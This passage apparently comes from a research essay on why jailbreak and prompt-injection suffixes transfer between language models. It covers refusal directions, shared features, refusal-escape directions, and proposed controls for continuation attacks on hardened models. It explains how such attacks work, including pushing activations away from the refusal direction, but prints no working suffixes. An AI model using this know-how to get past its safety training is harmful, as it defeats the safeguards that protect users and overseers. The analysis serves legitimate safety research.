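A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that we consider superficial and deep safety equally likely at first, and that the attack succeeds on 88% of superficially hardened models. The probability that a model is superficial, given a successful attack, is

0.88 / (0.88 + q)

where q is the success rate on deeply hardened models. If q is 0.1, the probability rises from 50% to 90%. If q is 0.8, it rises only to 52%. The experiments with continuation attacks provide no estimate of q, because nobody has run them on a model known to have deep safety training.

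A rival explanation is that related models share the features that a suffix exploits. A feature here is a property of the text that the network represents internally, such as its topic or whether it contains an instruction. If models learn these features in pre-training and fine-tuning leaves them in place, a suffix could keep working no matter how thoroughly developers trained the model to refuse.

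The attacks on Meta-SecAlign-8B partly support this explanation. The universal suffix from Llama-3 succeeded on 63.9% of prompts, but the universal suffixes from Mistral and Qwen succeeded on none. All of these suffixes came from models with the SecAlign defence, so a shared gap in the defence wasn't enough for a suffix to transfer, and the underlying models had to be related too. But the three model families also split text into tokens differently, so the Mistral and Qwen suffixes may have failed because they became different token sequences on Llama.

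Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for jailbreaks in *One Leak Away*. They ran GCG on several released chat models and tested the resulting prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts transferred much better from a model to its own descendants than to the descendants of other models. The researchers could also predict which prompts would transfer by applying a linear classifier to the original model's internal states, so the relevant information was present before fine-tuning. This fine-tuning was meant to adapt the models to particular tasks, not to improve their safety, so the result shows that weaknesses can survive fine-tuning in general.

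Relatedness may matter because it makes models represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly, and they measured the similarity of two models by how much their lists overlapped. They tested transfer with 10,329 jailbreak prompts. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all pairs of models with very similar representations, and sometimes between dissimilar models too.

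Angell and colleagues then tried to cause transfer by making models more alike. They trained one model to imitate another's responses to harmless requests, and included the imitating model's own refusals in the training data to preserve its safety. When a Qwen model imitated a larger Gemma model, their similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from an average of about 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it had imitated. The same happened with two other pairs.

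This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation, but imitation changes more than internal representations. The Qwen model probably also learned to phrase its answers like Gemma, which may make an attack that aims for a particular response transfer better.

Ball and colleagues studied how suffixes relate to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found in models' activations. They measured how far a suffix pushes the activations away from refusal:

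push = (activation without the suffix) · v − (activation with the suffix) · v

where v is the refusal direction. Suffixes with a larger push transferred better, and prompts that activated refusal less strongly were easier to jailbreak. The similarity in meaning between two prompts hardly mattered. These results are compatible with both explanations. Suppressing a refusal signal is how one would expect an attack on a thin layer to work, but it could work equally well against a model with more extensive safety training that still relied on this signal.

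Attacks can also transfer between networks that have had no safety training. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes this to networks representing more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap. A small change to the input can then strengthen one feature while weakening another. In small artificial models, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as their features became arranged in the same way. This makes a shared arrangement of features a plausible cause of transfer, though the experiments used artificial models and image classifiers, whose inputs, unlike text, can change by tiny amounts.

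Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, go further and argue that even thorough safety training may leave weaknesses of this kind. They treat the input X as continuous and look for small changes that make the model more willing to answer without changing how harmful it considers the request. Such a change is a refusal-escape direction:

R(X) = P(Jᵀ Y)

Here Y is an internal direction that separates answering from refusing, and J describes how the internal state changes with the input. P removes the part that would affect the model's judgement of harm.

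For example, suppose a model refuses when 2h + 0.5u is greater than zero, where h is how harmful the request seems and u is some unrelated property. The gradient of this score is (2, 0.5). Removing the part related to harm leaves (0, 0.5), so an attacker can still lower the score by changing u. A request with h = 1 and u = 0 scores 2. Lowering u to −4 brings the score to zero, so the model no longer refuses, even though h is still 1.

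Chen, Liu and Cao prove that these directions come partly from a network's normalisation steps, its residual connections and a mismatch at its final layer. These contributions disappear only if the network satisfies exact mathematical conditions. Otherwise, its attention and MLP layers must cancel them while still letting the model answer harmless requests, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

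If this is right, deep safety training might not protect a model from continuation attacks, and q could be high. But the proof assumes that the model's sensitivity to harm is confined to certain directions. It also doesn't show that an escape direction is large enough to matter or that an attacker can follow it using real tokens.

The two explanations are compatible, since safety training could be superficial because it doesn't change shared features. But the explanations have different implications for developers. More safety training of the same kind might make the safety behavior less superficial without changing the features the attacks exploit.

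### Controls that could separate the explanations

Yang and colleagues' controls for extra steps and different starting points don't show whether the particular sequence of models matters. An attacker could test this by visiting the checkpoints in random order, keeping the hardened model last and using as many GCG steps as before. The attack through 51 mixtures of weights doesn't answer the question, because it still went through the models in order from weak to hardened.

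If the shuffled chain did about as well as the ordered one, gradual hardening wouldn't be the reason for the attack's success. Moving between different models might instead help the search escape local minima, as random perturbations did in Dunlavy and O'Leary's experiments. If the shuffled chain's success rate fell close to the 12% of direct GCG, that would show that the order matters.

Another useful control would replace the middle of the chain with copies of the undefended Llama-3 fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as translation or arithmetic, keeping the distances in weight space about the same. These models would share Llama-3's vocabulary and most of its features but would have had none of SecAlign's training. If the attack still worked, it would not depend on partial versions of the defence. A similar result with models from other families would be even more surprising, although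 their different vocabularies would make it harder to transfer a suffix.

To test whether safety training is superficial, researchers would need to train models from scratch. They could train small language models with safe behaviour in the training data throughout, and compare them with models of the same size that received safety training only at the end. Functional homotopy can create a chain for either kind, since it requires only the finished model. The success rate on the models trained for safety from the start would give an estimate of q, provided that other tests confirmed that their safety went deeper. At the other extreme, researchers could test models with a deliberately superficial defence, such as one trained only to begin with a fixed refusal.

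These tests need more prompts than most existing tests use. With 50 prompts per chain, the gap between success rates of 88% and 70% would be only slightly larger than chance could easily explain. With 20 prompts, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

Researchers could also examine directly how the suffix works by giving the hardened model a prompt with the suffix, giving the weakened model the same prompt without it, and comparing the two models' activations layer by layer. If the suffix merely unblocks the old behaviour, the activations should become similar once the refusal signal has gone. If they remain different while both models give the response the attacker wants, the suffix produces that response in another way.
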